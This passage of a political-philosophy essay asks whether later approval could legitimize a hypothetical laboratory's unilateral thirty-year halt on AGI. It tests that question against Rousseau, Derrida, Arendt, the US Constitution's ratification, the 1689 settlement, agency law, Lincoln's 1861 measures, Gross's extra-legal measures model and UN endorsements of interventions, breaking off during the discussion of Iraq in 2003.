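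The owner of a rival company would be a similarly good judge. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that she would approve if the danger was real, but only a 5 percent chance if it was not. Her approval would raise the chance that the danger was real from 5 percent to about 39 percent, whereas approval from the person picked at random would raise it only to 5.3 percent. Most of this evidence comes from the report, which other people can read. But her approval shows that the report convinced someone who had good reason to look for mistakes.

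## Foundings and revolutions approved after the fact

A person who approves of the halt afterwards can give up only their own complaint. A nation's later approval seems able to bind even those who objected. Most Americans treat the Constitution of 1787 as binding on the whole country, although the delegates who drafted it exceeded their instructions and many people opposed it. A defender of the laboratory could hope that humanity will one day accept the halt in the same way, and that this acceptance will count for everyone.

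### A people that does not exist yet

A founding cannot easily get its authority from the people if they become a people only through the founding. Rousseau described a version of this puzzle in *The Social Contract* (1762). He thought that those who live under laws should write them. But to recognize good laws, they would need a public spirit they can acquire only by living under such laws, so "the effect would have to become the cause".

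Rousseau's answer was a lawgiver, an exceptionally wise person who drafts the laws but has no right to enact them. Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta, resigned the throne before he gave the city its laws. The officials who wrote Rome's first code told the Romans that nothing they proposed could become law without the people's consent. Rousseau insisted on a free vote because without one, nobody can be sure that the lawgiver wants what the people want for their common good. But he also expected the lawgiver to credit the laws to the gods, since ordinary people might not follow the reasons for them. This makes the vote less free, because people can hardly reject laws they believe a god wrote.

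Like Rousseau's lawgiver, the laboratory's leaders think they see something that most people will appreciate only later. Unlike him, they act without a vote. Rousseau also thought that timing helps to tell a lawgiver from a tyrant, since usurpers use public terror to pass laws that people would never adopt when calm. If the danger from AGI is real, the laboratory did not choose its moment to exploit public terror. But people who accepted the halt while terrified would still need a chance to reconsider once they were calm.

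The French philosopher Jacques Derrida found a similar circle in the American Declaration of Independence. Its signers claimed the authority of the "good people" of the colonies, but Derrida thought they were not a single people until the Declaration made them one. Critical Legal Thinking's *Declarations of Independence* (2013) quotes his conclusion, "The signature invents the signer." He was using the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between statements that make something true, as when a registrar pronounces a couple married, and statements that only report it, as when a guest says they are married. Derrida thought the Declaration had to seem to do both. If the Americans were already free, the signers were only reporting their freedom, but if the signatures made them free, nobody had yet authorized the signers.

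*Legitimacy, Signature and Sovereignty in Derrida* (Kitus, 2021) explains how the Declaration gets around this through what Derrida called "fabulous retroactivity". Once the new state exists, its people can say that the signers had the right to sign all along. The Declaration's appeals to God and the laws of nature help to hide the initial lack of that right by suggesting that a higher authority had already approved.

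J. Claude Evans objected that the colonies already had representative bodies, which had sent the signers to Congress. Kitus (2014), in *A Post-Structuralist "Concept" of Legitimacy*, replies that the Declaration still created something new, an American people with a right to determine its own future. Evans's point still matters for later approval. New York's delegates abstained from the vote on independence on July 2, 1776, because they had no instructions to support it, and New York's congress approved independence a week later. That congress existed before the Declaration and could have refused, so its approval was not circular. But it could not consent for the loyalists, who wanted to remain British. Tens of thousands of them eventually left.

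Derrida explains how a claim to speak for a people can succeed, but not when it deserves to. If the laboratory announced the halt "in the name of humanity" and people came to accept that claim, the announcement would also have created the collective signer it claimed to speak for. A group that had lied about the danger could succeed in the same way.

### Mutual promises

The political theorist Hannah Arendt, in *On Revolution* (1963), thought the Americans had largely escaped the circle because they were used to governing themselves. In her view, people create political power by binding themselves to one another with promises, as the colonists had done in their local compacts and assemblies. The break with Britain removed their king but left these bodies in place. In France, the old institutions had rested on privilege rather than mutual promises, so the revolution dissolved the ties between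 people. Its leaders claimed to act for the people as a mass, which then overthrew them too.

Arendt thought the American government's lasting authority came from the act of founding, which Americans went on remembering and revering, and from their ability to amend the Constitution. Amendments let later generations add to the founding they inherited. She did not think promises alone could give a government this authority, because later generations had not made them.

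As Kitus explains, Arendt also thought that each person consents alone, whereas people promise in one another's presence. If she is right, a billion separate messages of approval to the laboratory would not amount to a founding, since the senders would have promised one another nothing. Arendt added that the way a founder begins sets the principle for whatever follows. The American principle, she thought, was common deliberation and mutual promise. The halt would set a much worse one, that whoever can act alone may decide for everyone.

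Honig (1991), in *Declarations of Independence*, compares Arendt's and Derrida's readings of the Declaration and thinks Derrida understood it better. Arendt regretted its references to God and to self-evident truth, because a self-evident truth leaves people nothing to agree on. She emphasized the words "we hold these truths", which express a joint commitment. Honig thinks this dismisses the rest of the text too easily. According to Bard HAC's *Arendt on the Declaration of Independence* (2013), Honig also thinks Arendt says too little about what people must have in common before they can make such promises.

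Honig nevertheless values Arendt's idea of authority, which she considers suited to democracy. She connects it with "resistibility", meaning that people can challenge and revise what the founders did. If no founding is fully authorized at the start, what people can do about it afterwards matters a great deal. People living under the halt could criticize it but not revise it. The laboratory might also treat its estimate of the danger as self-evident, even though well-informed people dispute it.

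### Ratifying the Constitution

Because the votes on the US Constitution were recorded, we can check how far later approval supplied the authority its drafters lacked. Under the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that had united the thirteen states since 1781, any change needed the approval of Congress and every state legislature. In 1787 Congress called a convention to revise the Articles. Delegates from every state except Rhode Island met behind closed doors in Philadelphia and wrote a new constitution instead. It would take effect once special conventions in nine states had ratified it, and only among the states that did so.

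James Madison, one of its main authors, defended this in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays. In number 40 he argued that the delegates had only made a proposal, and that the people's approval would "blot out antecedent errors and irregularities", which is a claim of retrospective consent. In number 43 he defended dropping the unanimity rule by appealing to necessity and self-preservation, much as the laboratory would.

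The approval of the US Constitution was only partly retrospective. It came after the delegates had exceeded their instructions but before the new government had any power. If fewer than nine states had ratified, the Articles of Confederation would have stayed in force. The laboratory, by contrast, would be asking people to approve something it had already done to them.

Delaware, New Jersey and Georgia ratified unanimously, but several other states came close to refusing.

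| State | Date | For | Against | Delegates who would have had to switch to produce a majority against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | February 1788 | 187 | 168 | 10 |
| New Hampshire | June 1788 | 57 | 47 | 6 |
| Virginia | June 1788 | 89 | 79 | 6 |
| New York | July 1788 | 30 | 27 | 2 |
| Rhode Island | May 1790 | 34 | 32 | 2 |

Newspapers printed the whole text of the proposed Constitution, and opponents published long attacks on it. Supporters in New Hampshire adjourned the convention's first session because they expected to lose. In Massachusetts, they won over doubtful delegates by agreeing to recommend amendments. North Carolina's convention declined to ratify in 1788, and the state joined only in November 1789, after Congress had proposed a bill of rights. Ten amendments took effect in 1791, so the opponents changed the Constitution even though they had lost the fight over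 ratification. James Monroe, who voted against ratification in Virginia, later became president.

The process was not always fair. In Pennsylvania, opponents stayed away from the assembly to deny it the quorum it needed to call a convention, and a crowd dragged two of them back. Most people also had no vote, including almost all women, nearly 700,000 enslaved people (about 18 percent of the population), the Native nations, and, in many states, men without enough property. New York, however, let all free adult male citizens choose delegates. The historian Charles Beard estimated in 1913 that about 160,000 people voted for delegates across the country, or roughly one inhabitant in twenty-five.

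These voters could not consent for anyone else, so ratification is good evidence that many voters agreed to the Constitution but weak evidence that "the people" did.

Rhode Island's approval is the most doubtful. When its towns voted in March 1788, about 2,700 people opposed the Constitution and about 240 supported it, although many supporters refused to vote. By 1790 every other state had joined. On May 18 the US Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with Rhode Island and demand money from it, and the city of Providence threatened to leave the state. On May 29 Rhode Island's convention ratified the Constitution by two votes.

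The other states may have been free to choose their trading partners, but they had promised to change the Articles only unanimously, and they put Rhode Island in a difficult position by breaking that promise. Its delegates still had a choice, since refusing would have been expensive but survivable, and 32 of them did refuse. However, the delegates' approval shows much less about what Rhode Islanders wanted than the vote of 1788 does.

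### A convention that called itself a Parliament

England's settlement of 1689 began in November 1688, when William of Orange, the leading figure in the Dutch government, invaded at the invitation of several English noblemen. King James II, a Catholic whom many Protestants feared, fled to France in December. With James gone, no one could lawfully summon a Parliament, because only a monarch had that power. On the advice of an improvised meeting of lords and former members of Parliament, William asked the country to elect a Convention instead.

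The Convention met in January 1689. The House of Commons resolved that James had "abdicated" and that the throne was vacant. The Lords at first rejected this wording. A plan to keep James as king in name while a regent governed had lost among them by only two or three votes. William then let it be known that he would not serve as regent and would go home if he did not get the crown. The Lords gave way, and in February the Convention offered the crown to William and his wife Mary, James's daughter. Ten days after they accepted, an act declared the Convention a Parliament.

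That act is an almost pure example of the circle. The Convention had authority to pass it only if the Convention was already a Parliament and had the assent of a king and queen it had itself chosen. A new Parliament confirmed the Convention's acts in 1690, but William and Mary had summoned that Parliament. Some Tory peers accepted making the earlier acts valid from then on but objected to declaring that they had always been valid. The final text nevertheless read that these acts "were and are" laws.

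The peers had a good point. A later act can change what holds from then on, as cancelling a debt does, but it can't change whether the Convention had authority at the time. Rousseau mocked the legal scholar Jean Barbeyrac for a more evasive solution. He wrote that Barbeyrac, who dedicated a book to George I, had to call James's expulsion an "abdication" to avoid making William a usurper.

The settlement still involved some choice. William ordered his soldiers out of towns that were holding elections, and the Convention could choose between several arrangements, though it could hardly have brought James back while Dutch troops guarded London. The electorate was also a small minority of men. Hume remarked in *Of the Original Contract* that the majority of seven hundred people had decided the matter for nearly ten million.

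Later Parliaments gave the settlement stronger support than the confirmation of 1690 did. They controlled the monarch's money, met every year, and could alter what the Convention had done, as Parliament did in 1701 when it changed the line of succession again. But the Archbishop of Canterbury and about four hundred other clergymen lost their posts for refusing to swear allegiance to the new monarchs. An oath that people swore to avoid dismissal is poor evidence of what they believed.

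### Usurpers who succeed

Hume gave another explanation of how rulers like William become legitimate. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) he wrote that princes often seem to "acquire a right from their successors, as well as from their ancestors". If a usurper's family keeps the throne, people grow used to its rule, and in their imagination they extend the present king's right back to the first. Hume thought William's title may have been open to dispute at first, but that it had gained sufficient authority by his own time because three monarchs had succeeded William on the same basis.

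Hume thought that people owe obedience because society needs stable government, and that time and habit settle whom they should obey. He was not claiming that the subjects of William's successors had consented to his invasion, so his account does not support a claim of retrospective consent. It also favours anyone who stays in power long enough. Hume noted that people treated Julius Caesar as the first Roman emperor and the earlier generals Sulla and Marius as usurpers, although their claims to rule were really the same. If people living thirty years after the halt regard the laboratory's leaders as founders, this may show only that the halt lasted.

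The German philosopher Immanuel Kant more sharply separated the duty to obey a government from approval of how it came to power. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he argued that revolution is always wrong, because a people can act as one only through the legal order that the revolution destroys. He also argued that once a revolution has succeeded, its unlawful beginning does not release anyone from the duty to obey the new government. He based both conclusions on people's need for a common legal order. Unlike Kelsen, Kant was claiming something about what people ought to do.

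Kant's position would allow someone to obey a government founded by rebels and still call the rebels wrongdoers. The laboratory would not gain even this claim to obedience, because the halt leaves existing states in place. People would owe their obedience to those states, including any that put the laboratory's leaders on trial.

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant also held that a principle affecting other people's rights is unjust if making it public would defeat its purpose. Rebels fail this test because announcing their plan in advance would defeat it. Police raids can pass, even though their dates are secret, because a legislature can openly adopt the rule that permits them and the raids still work. The laboratory would probably fail. If it openly adopted the rule that it may halt AGI whenever it is sincerely convinced of a danger, its rivals and governments would try to stop it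 first.

### What made the approval credible

The American conventions heard serious arguments on both sides, could refuse, and created a government whose founding law people could later change. Debate is of little use if the vote can go only one way, and even a free vote settles little for people born later unless they can reopen the question. England met all three conditions to a lesser degree, because William's army and his threat to leave narrowed the choice.

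A vote on the halt could follow a long and open debate, but the halt would continue whatever people decided. In New York's vote, by contrast, two delegates could have kept the state out of the new union.

The Constitution shows why the power to amend matters. It stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people until 1808 and forbade any amendment to that clause before then. For twenty years, no majority could lawfully use the national government to end the trade, and the people who suffered most from the clause had no vote on it. The halt on AGI would last ten years longer than that restriction did.

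The comparison is limited because the clause protected a terrible crime, while the halt aims to save everyone's life. But the halt's good aim would not make a mistake any easier to correct.

### Whether humanity is a people

Even a fair vote would need people entitled to cast it. Rousseau thought a people was ready for laws if some common origin, interest or agreement already united it, and if every member could be known to every other. Humanity has a common interest in surviving, but eight billion people cannot know one another. No modern country could meet that second condition either, so humanity's failure to meet it does not prove much.

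Arendt's conditions are more useful. The colonists had assemblies that could deliberate, send delegates and make promises on their behalf. Humanity has the United Nations, whose 1945 Charter opens with "We the peoples", but governments wrote and ratified the Charter, and some of them did not represent their own people. There is no globally elected body that can say yes or no for humanity, and no rule requires a minority to accept a worldwide majority's answer. A global referendum would therefore show only what most voters thought.

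Perhaps the halt could help to create such a people. Survivors might conclude that no single company should be able to decide for everyone again, and elect a world assembly to prevent it. On Derrida's account, the assembly's claim to speak for humanity could become true partly because people came to act on it. This would be a real founding, made by the survivors rather than the laboratory. If the assembly then approved of the halt, it would be much like the Parliament of 1690, which owed its existence to the act it confirmed. The assembly's approval would count for more if it were also able to refuse.

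### What people could go on to govern

The Constitution and the English settlement created institutions that people could staff, argue in and use for purposes their founders had not foreseen. The halt creates an obstacle that nobody can hold office in, appeal to or amend, so it leaves later generations little to add to in Arendt's sense.

A defender could reply that the halt does not need to found anything. It keeps people alive, and their existing countries can keep governing themselves in every other respect. If the danger was real, this would help to justify the halt, but the defender would have to give up the hope that humanity could authorize it as Americans authorized their Constitution.

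The laboratory could leave people more to decide than the halt itself by handing control of its AGI to a convention that countries had freely elected. The convention could decide who may use the AGI and for what, how to compensate those who lost most, and what should happen when the thirty years end. If its members debated these questions openly and could vote against the laboratory's wishes, their decisions could gain real authority, even though the laboratory had no right to create the situation. That authority would cover only what the convention could actually decide.

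## Officials who break the law and seek approval afterwards

The American state conventions ratified a constitution that had not yet taken effect, but in private law people usually ratify something that has already happened. If a gallery's assistant buys a painting in the gallery's name without permission, and the owner approves when she finds out, the purchase binds her as if she had authorized it from the start. Officials who broke the law in an emergency have asked legislatures for similar approval, and a laboratory that had halted AGI might do the same.

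### Ratifying what an agent did

Lawyers call the assistant the agent, the owner the principal and the seller the third party. DeMott writes in *Ratification* that the rules are meant to ensure that the principal really consents and that the delay does not unfairly harm the third party. DeMott was the chief drafter of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law.

The purchase takes effect from the day the assistant made it because courts treat the parties as if he had had authority that day. This is not the backwards causation that Van De Veer found mysterious, since courts do not hold that he really had authority then.

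A principal can ratify an act only if the person who did it was acting as an agent or claimed to be one. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* describes a lawsuit over an advertising text message that a marketing firm sent without authorization. The plaintiff argued that five other companies had ratified the message, but the court disagreed, partly because the firm had neither been an agent nor claimed to be one. Under the definition in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent acts under the principal's control, and no outsider controls the laboratory. Its leaders may believe they are acting for humanity, but they don't tell anyone this until the halt is complete.

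The principal must also have existed when the agent acted. A company therefore cannot ratify a contract its founders signed before setting it up, and people born during the halt could not ratify it. The newborn nephew is a borderline case. American law would let him ratify as an adult, because it requires him to be competent only when he ratifies. English and Scots law would not, because he was not competent when the laboratory acted.

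Next, the principal must know the material facts. DeMott describes a man whose lawyer settled his injury claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The man recovered the same amount from a fund for clients of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping this money, but the court refused to assume so without further investigation, since nothing he signed indicated that he approved the settlement. After the halt, nobody may ever learn whether the rival's AGI would have killed everyone. People could still ratify the halt, because American law allows ratification by those who realize that they lack some of the facts. But if the laboratory hid evidence that the rival's AGI was safe, the people who approved the halt would not be bound by their approval.

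A principal must ratify the whole act or none of it. The gallery owner cannot keep the painting and disown the lies her assistant told to get it. Someone who says "I'm glad you stopped the rival, but thirty years is far too long" has therefore not ratified the halt.

Timing matters because the principal can wait to see whether the bargain turns out well. If an agent sells a house without authority and it burns down before the owner approves, the owner cannot ratify the sale and make the buyer pay for the ruins. American law also lets the third party withdraw before the principal decides. In the halt example, the closest equivalent to a third party is a rival company, which never made a bargain and cannot withdraw from the halt. A government that approved the halt after fifteen prosperous years would have had time to see the results, while the company bore the loss.

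Keeping a benefit can count as ratification, but not if the principal had an independent claim to it. People already had a right not to die in a catastrophe that someone else caused, so they do not ratify anything by staying alive. Principals also do not release an agent from liability if they approve only to avoid a further loss. In one of DeMott's examples, an agent lends the principal's money without authority and the borrower goes bankrupt. The principal may claim the money from the borrower and still sue the agent. Similarly, a hospital that buys AI services from the laboratory because nobody else can supply them has not given up its complaint about the halt.

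In American courts, the people who argue that a principal ratified an act are nearly always third parties who want the principal to pay. If a government could adopt the halt as its own act, the families of people who died in the disruption might be able to sue the government as well as the laboratory, a drawback of ratification that the laboratory's supporters might not expect.

### Jefferson's guardian

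In 1803 American envoys in Paris agreed to buy Louisiana from France for about $15 million, which roughly doubled the size of the United States. President Thomas Jefferson thought the Constitution gave the federal government no power to do this. In a letter to a Kentucky senator, *To John C. Breckinridge* (August 12, 1803), he admitted to "an act beyond the Constitution". He compared himself to a guardian who invests his ward's money in neighbouring land and tells him when he grows up, "I pretend to no right to bind you: you may disavow me". He wrote that he expected Congress to pay for the land and then ask the nation for a constitutional amendment approving an act the nation had not authorized.

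Jefferson also wrote that people would have made the purchase themselves if they had been in a position to. He used this claim of hypothetical consent only to explain why he had taken the risk, and he left the nation free to say no.

Jefferson did not keep to this standard. Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, points out that he made the admission in a private letter, not in public. Later that month he told his attorney general that the less said about the constitutional difficulty, the better. Congress never proposed the amendment, and in 1828 the Supreme Court held that the government could acquire territory by treaty after all.

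The Senate had a real choice because it voted in October, two months before the United States took possession, but the people of Louisiana had none. Thomas Paine, in *To Thomas Jefferson* (1803), assumed that they knew little or nothing of elections and were not yet ready to take part in them. Enslaved people and Native nations had even less say. Jefferson could at least claim to be the guardian of the nation that had elected him, but nobody has given the laboratory authority over anything except its own business.

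### What Congress approved in 1861

Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter in April 1861, while Congress was not in session. President Abraham Lincoln responded with several measures, some of which the Constitution seemed to reserve for Congress. He called a special session for July 4 and told Congress that he had taken these measures, "whether strictly legal or not", trusting that it would ratify them.

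| Lincoln's measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Calling out 75,000 militia (April 15) | Congress approved it on August 6 |
| Blockading Southern ports (April 19 and 27) | Congress did not name it, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1863 by five votes to four |
| Suspending habeas corpus in some areas (from April 27) | Congress left it out in 1861 and passed a separate law in 1863 |
| Calling for three-year volunteers and enlarging the army and navy (May 3) | Congress approved it on August 6 |

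Congress put its approval in the third section of a law that raised soldiers' pay. The text on GovInfo covers President Lincoln's acts concerning the army, the navy, the militia and volunteers, and makes them valid as if Congress had authorized them beforehand. As a result, the Supreme Court held in a decision on Justia that a private who had enlisted on July 15, 1861 was entitled to the $100 bounty that Lincoln had promised in May without authority.

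Habeas corpus is a prisoner's right to have a judge decide whether their detention is lawful. The Constitution allows its suspension during a rebellion but does not specify who may suspend it. Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled in May 1861 that only Congress could, but the army kept holding the prisoner whose case he had heard. A Senate resolution that would have approved the suspension along with the other measures never came to a final vote.

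In March 1863 Congress authorized the president to suspend habeas corpus for the rest of the war, without settling whether he had been entitled to do so earlier. The same law protected officials who had carried out his orders. Its fourth section, printed in *Series III Volume III* of the Union's war records, made a presidential order a defence against any lawsuit or prosecution over a search, seizure or imprisonment. People whom the army had wrongly imprisoned lost much of their chance of compensation without their consent.

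Lincoln also told Congress that he believed he had done nothing beyond its constitutional powers. His request for ratification was reasonable on that basis, because Congress could have authorized a larger army in March and so could approve one in August. No legislature could have authorized a company to halt AGI in other countries, so none could ratify the halt on those countries' behalf. Four of the nine justices in the blockade case doubted even Congress's power to ratify. They thought that seizing ships without authority was void and that later approval could not make it valid at the owners' expense.

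### Gross's extra-legal measures

The legal scholar Oren Gross generalized from cases like these to propose what he calls the extra-legal measures model. Officials who believe that only an illegal act can prevent a catastrophe may carry it out, but they must then openly disclose what they did and admit that it was illegal. The public then decides what happens to them. It may force them to resign, or impeach, sue or prosecute them. It may instead ratify what they did, for instance through a law that protects them from lawsuits or by re-electing them after a campaign about the issue.

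Gross illustrates the model with police who torture a prisoner to find a bomb that could kill thousands of people. He thinks the law should ban torture without exception, because governments would stretch any exception for emergencies and it would gradually become part of ordinary law. Under his model the ban stays in place, and the police have to hope a jury or legislature will forgive them.

Gross separates the question of what to do in an emergency from the question of whether it was wrong. John Locke thought rulers could act against the law for the public good because people tacitly allowed it in advance. Gross instead wants people to approve each act explicitly after it has happened. If they say nothing, the official remains liable. Officials can't be sure they will get approval, and this is meant to deter them from breaking the law unless the danger is very great.

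His best example is Captain George Little of the US Navy. In 1799 Congress had allowed the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports, but President John Adams's orders also covered ships sailing from them. Little followed the orders and captured the *Flying Fish*, a Danish ship that had left a French port. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that the orders could not make the seizure lawful, and that Little had to pay damages to the ship's owners. Congress reimbursed him three years later.

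Other officials have waited much longer for approval. In 1815 a judge in New Orleans fined General Andrew Jackson $1,000 for ignoring a court order and imprisoning the judge. Congress repaid the fine 29 years later.

### Routine approval, secrecy and the people who lose

If officials can count on approval, the threat of punishment will not deter them. Gross concedes that when people sue American officials for violating their constitutional rights, the government pays the damages almost automatically. He replies that the idea of personal liability is sound even if the system works badly. He is right about the idea, but his model depends on officials being unsure what will happen to them.

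The duty to disclose is also unreliable, because an official permitted to break any law to prevent a catastrophe may conclude that telling the public would be catastrophic too. Gross acknowledges this objection in a footnote. He could reply that such an official is no longer following the model, but that does not help people who never find out what happened. In *Necessary but Illegitimate*, Mokrosinska argues more generally that necessity alone does not make government secrecy legitimate.

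The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus raises a deeper objection in *Constitution of Law*, arguing that recent American proposals for dealing with terrorism end up supporting Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party and thought that law could not govern an emergency. Gross agrees with Schmitt that general rules cannot anticipate every crisis, but denies that this leaves officials free to do as they like. In his model, an illegal act stays illegal however necessary it was, and the public has the final say. He also argues that officials who openly admit breaking a rule show that they still recognize it. This answers Schmitt in theory, but in practice it depends on the public being able to punish officials whom the law has just failed to stop.

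Gross's weakest replies concern people who are outvoted or have no vote. In 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt let the army remove about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. Congress backed his order with criminal penalties a month later, and the Supreme Court treated this as ratification. Many of the older immigrants could not vote, because the law barred them from becoming citizens. Roosevelt never admitted acting illegally, so he was not following Gross's model, but the approval of his order shows how readily a majority can approve a wrong done to a minority. In 1948 Congress agreed to pay for some of the property lost by those removed, but it did not apologize or compensate survivors for their detention until 1988.

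Gross considers making violations of certain rights impossible to ratify, but doubts that this fits a model in which the people decide. He argues that no constitution will save liberty if people stop caring about it, but this is little help to a minority that cares about it deeply. His more useful suggestion is that victims may still receive compensation after ratification, as the owners of the *Flying Fish* did. However, a legislature can also deny them compensation, as the law of 1863 shows.

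### The laboratory asks for approval

Gross wrote about public officials, and the laboratory's leaders are not officials. Voters did not choose them, they swore no oath, and nobody outside the company can dismiss them. They do meet his next condition, since they sincerely believe the halt is necessary to prevent a catastrophe.

They could also meet his demand for candour, at least once the halt is complete. They would have to admit that they broke the law in nearly every country, and publish their evidence about the rival and their estimate of how many people the halt would kill. Some of this might help others to build a dangerous AGI, but nobody can build one for thirty years, so that risk would justify withholding only a few technical details.

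The laboratory's leaders are much less certain to risk punishment. Little was one captain, and a court could make him pay damages. The laboratory holds the only AGI and has just overridden every government on Earth, so its leaders would face a court only if they chose to. They could make the risk real by surrendering to the police and giving up control of the AGI before anyone decided their case.

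There is also no single public that could give this approval. A jury in their own country could acquit the laboratory's leaders, and the government there might be glad to pardon them, since the world's only AGI would be on its territory. Neither could approve the action on behalf of a family in another country whose daughter died in the disruption. Each country could decide only about offences under its own law, so one might pardon the leaders and another imprison them.

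Gross's model is more flexible than agency law, because the public may ratify an act in part. A legislature could approve of stopping the rival, refuse to approve of a thirty-year halt, and order the laboratory to compensate the woman of forty. If the laboratory's leaders had planned to seek such a judgment, they would have had a strong reason to choose a shorter halt. The police in Gross's example have finished torturing their prisoner by the time the public decides, whereas the halt would still have decades to run even if the legislature disapproved of it.

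## Unauthorized military interventions endorsed afterwards

Lincoln could ask Congress to ratify his measures because Congress had the power to authorize most of them. A government that sends its army abroad without permission has no world legislature to ask for ratification. The closest equivalent is the United Nations Security Council, which has sometimes praised military operations it never authorized, or helped to run a country after such an operation. A laboratory that had halted AGI might hope for a similar resolution, because few bodies have a better claim than the Council to speak for the world's governments.

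### The rule and two readings of later endorsement

The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states from using force against one another, with two exceptions. A state may defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council may authorize force once it has found a threat to the peace. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can veto it. A state may also send troops into another country if that country's government has consented by asking for them.

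The Charter's drafters deliberately made the self-defence exception narrow. In *When, If Ever, May States Deploy Military Force Without Prior Security Council Authorization?*, Franck (2001) recounts that an American delegate asked what his country could do about a hostile fleet that had set out but not yet attacked. Harold Stassen, the delegation's deputy head, answered that it could send its own fleet and be ready, but could not attack first. That answer also seems to rule out destroying a dangerous technology before anyone has used it.

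Franck thinks the UN has since relaxed the rule through its reactions to particular cases. He compares the Security Council and the General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, to juries that look at the facts and decide whether to excuse an illegal use of force. He counts explicit approval, silence and UN help with the aftermath as signs that they have excused it, so on his reading later endorsement validates the intervention.

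On the other reading, the Council manages the consequences of an intervention without approving the intervention itself. The Institut de Droit International's *Present Problems of the Use of Force in International Law* (2011), a resolution by an association of international lawyers, holds that the Council's failure to condemn an intervention must not be interpreted as "an implicit or ex post facto authorization". The Council may still authorize an operation already under way, but the authorization covers only what happens afterwards.

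### Liberia and Sierra Leone

The Council gave its clearest praise to a West African force. By August 1990 rebels held most of Liberia, and President Samuel Doe controlled only part of the capital. That month the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) landed a force called ECOMOG without the Council's authorization, and it was soon fighting Charles Taylor's rebels. On January 22, 1991 the Council's president issued a statement commending the West African leaders' efforts "to promote peace and normalcy in Liberia". In Resolution 788 of November 19, 1992, the Council imposed an arms embargo on Liberia, exempted ECOMOG from it, and commended ECOWAS for its efforts to restore "peace, security and stability".

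Franck calls the Council's support for ECOMOG retroactive authorization. De Wet, in *The evolving role of ECOWAS and the SADC in peace-operations*, doubts that it was. She accepts that the Council could develop a practice of authorizing force afterwards, but thinks it would have to do so unambiguously, or states would justify their wars with vague phrases the Council never meant for that purpose. When the Council authorizes force, it refers explicitly to Chapter VII of the Charter, which contains its enforcement powers. In Resolution 788 it used those powers only for the embargo. Its praise may also have concerned only ECOMOG's peacekeeping. But Vinuesa (2009), in *Present Problems of the Use of Force in International Law*, points out that when the Council praised ECOWAS, it presumably knew that ECOMOG was fighting.

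In Sierra Leone, soldiers overthrew the elected president, Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, on May 25, 1997. In October, the UN Security Council authorized ECOWAS to enforce an oil and arms embargo, stopping ships if necessary. In February 1998, ECOWAS's force, ECOMOG, went much further and drove the soldiers' government out of the capital by force. Kabbah returned in March, and in Resolution 1162 of April 17 the Council commended ECOMOG for its important role in restoring peace. Vinuesa thinks the October resolution could be read as approving force that ECOWAS had already used, but it could not have retrospectively approved the February attack, which came four months later.

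In both countries, consent given beforehand may explain more than the Council's praise does. Almost every government still recognized Kabbah, and he had asked for help. Doe had also asked, though he controlled so little of Liberia that some lawyers doubt he could still consent on its behalf. The laboratory's case differs from both because nobody has asked it to halt AGI.

African governments later argued openly for retroactive approval. In March 2005 the African Union adopted a common position on UN reform, known as the Ezulwini Consensus. The Union accepted that regional organizations need the Security Council's approval to intervene, but added that in urgent situations the Council could grant it "after the fact". World leaders did not adopt this wording at the UN summit that September. They agreed to act through the Council to protect people from atrocities, and De Wet concludes that this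 rules out protective force without the Council's authorization.

The African position also rests partly on prior consent. The African Union's members agreed in their founding treaty that the Union had a right to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Late approval by the Council would add to that consent, but the laboratory has no prior consent, so late approval would have to take its place.

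### Kosovo

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on March 24, 1999 to stop Yugoslav forces from attacking ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. It had no authorization from the UN Security Council, where Russia and China opposed the use of force. Two days later the Council voted on a draft resolution that called the bombing a "flagrant violation" of the UN Charter and demanded that it stop. Russia, China and Namibia voted for it, and the other twelve members voted against it.

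Franck treats this vote as a sign that the Council excused the war. But five of the twelve governments that voted against the draft belonged to NATO, so they were judging their own conduct. Vinuesa adds that Russia and China could have vetoed any resolution authorizing the war. The Council therefore would not have authorized the bombing, even though it refused to condemn it.

Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo on June 9. The next day the Council adopted Resolution 1244 by 14 votes to none, with China abstaining. The resolution put Kosovo under UN administration and authorized an international force to use "all necessary means" to carry out its tasks there. According to CounterPunch's *After Iraq Does the UN War Prevention System Have a Future* (2003), some lawyers argued that the UN's willingness to run Kosovo gave the war "a retroactive certification of legality". De Wet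 replies that the resolution concerns future action and expresses no support for the bombing.

Milano (2003), in *Security Council Action in the Balkans*, goes further and doubts that the Council could have cured the illegality just by endorsing the outcome. Yugoslavia had agreed to NATO's presence while NATO was bombing it, and a treaty is void if one side obtained it by unlawful force. Milano thinks the Council could have imposed the same terms on its own authority, but could not endorse a void agreement. He proposed that NATO sign a new agreement with Yugoslavia's government. If governments signed a settlement with the laboratory because they feared its AGI, the Council's endorsement would not make their consent free either.

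The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, which Sweden had set up, concluded in 2000 that the war was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Council had not authorized it, and legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the war freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. In Simmons's terms, this makes the war justified but does not give NATO the right to decide for everyone affected. Lawyers have not agreed on a general rule. Reisman (2017) notes that the Institut de Droit International put off deciding whether humanitarian intervention without the Council's authorization can be lawful.

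### Iraq in 2003

The United States and Britain gave up seeking a UN Security Council resolution to authorize the invasion of Iraq when they could not get the votes, and invaded on March 20, 2003. On May 22 the Council adopted Resolution 1483 by 14 votes to none, with Syria absent, and recognized the two countries' responsibilities as "occupying powers". On October 16 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1511, which authorized a multinational force under unified command to "take all necessary measures" for security in Iraq. France, Germany and Russia, which had opposed the invasion, voted for both resolutions.

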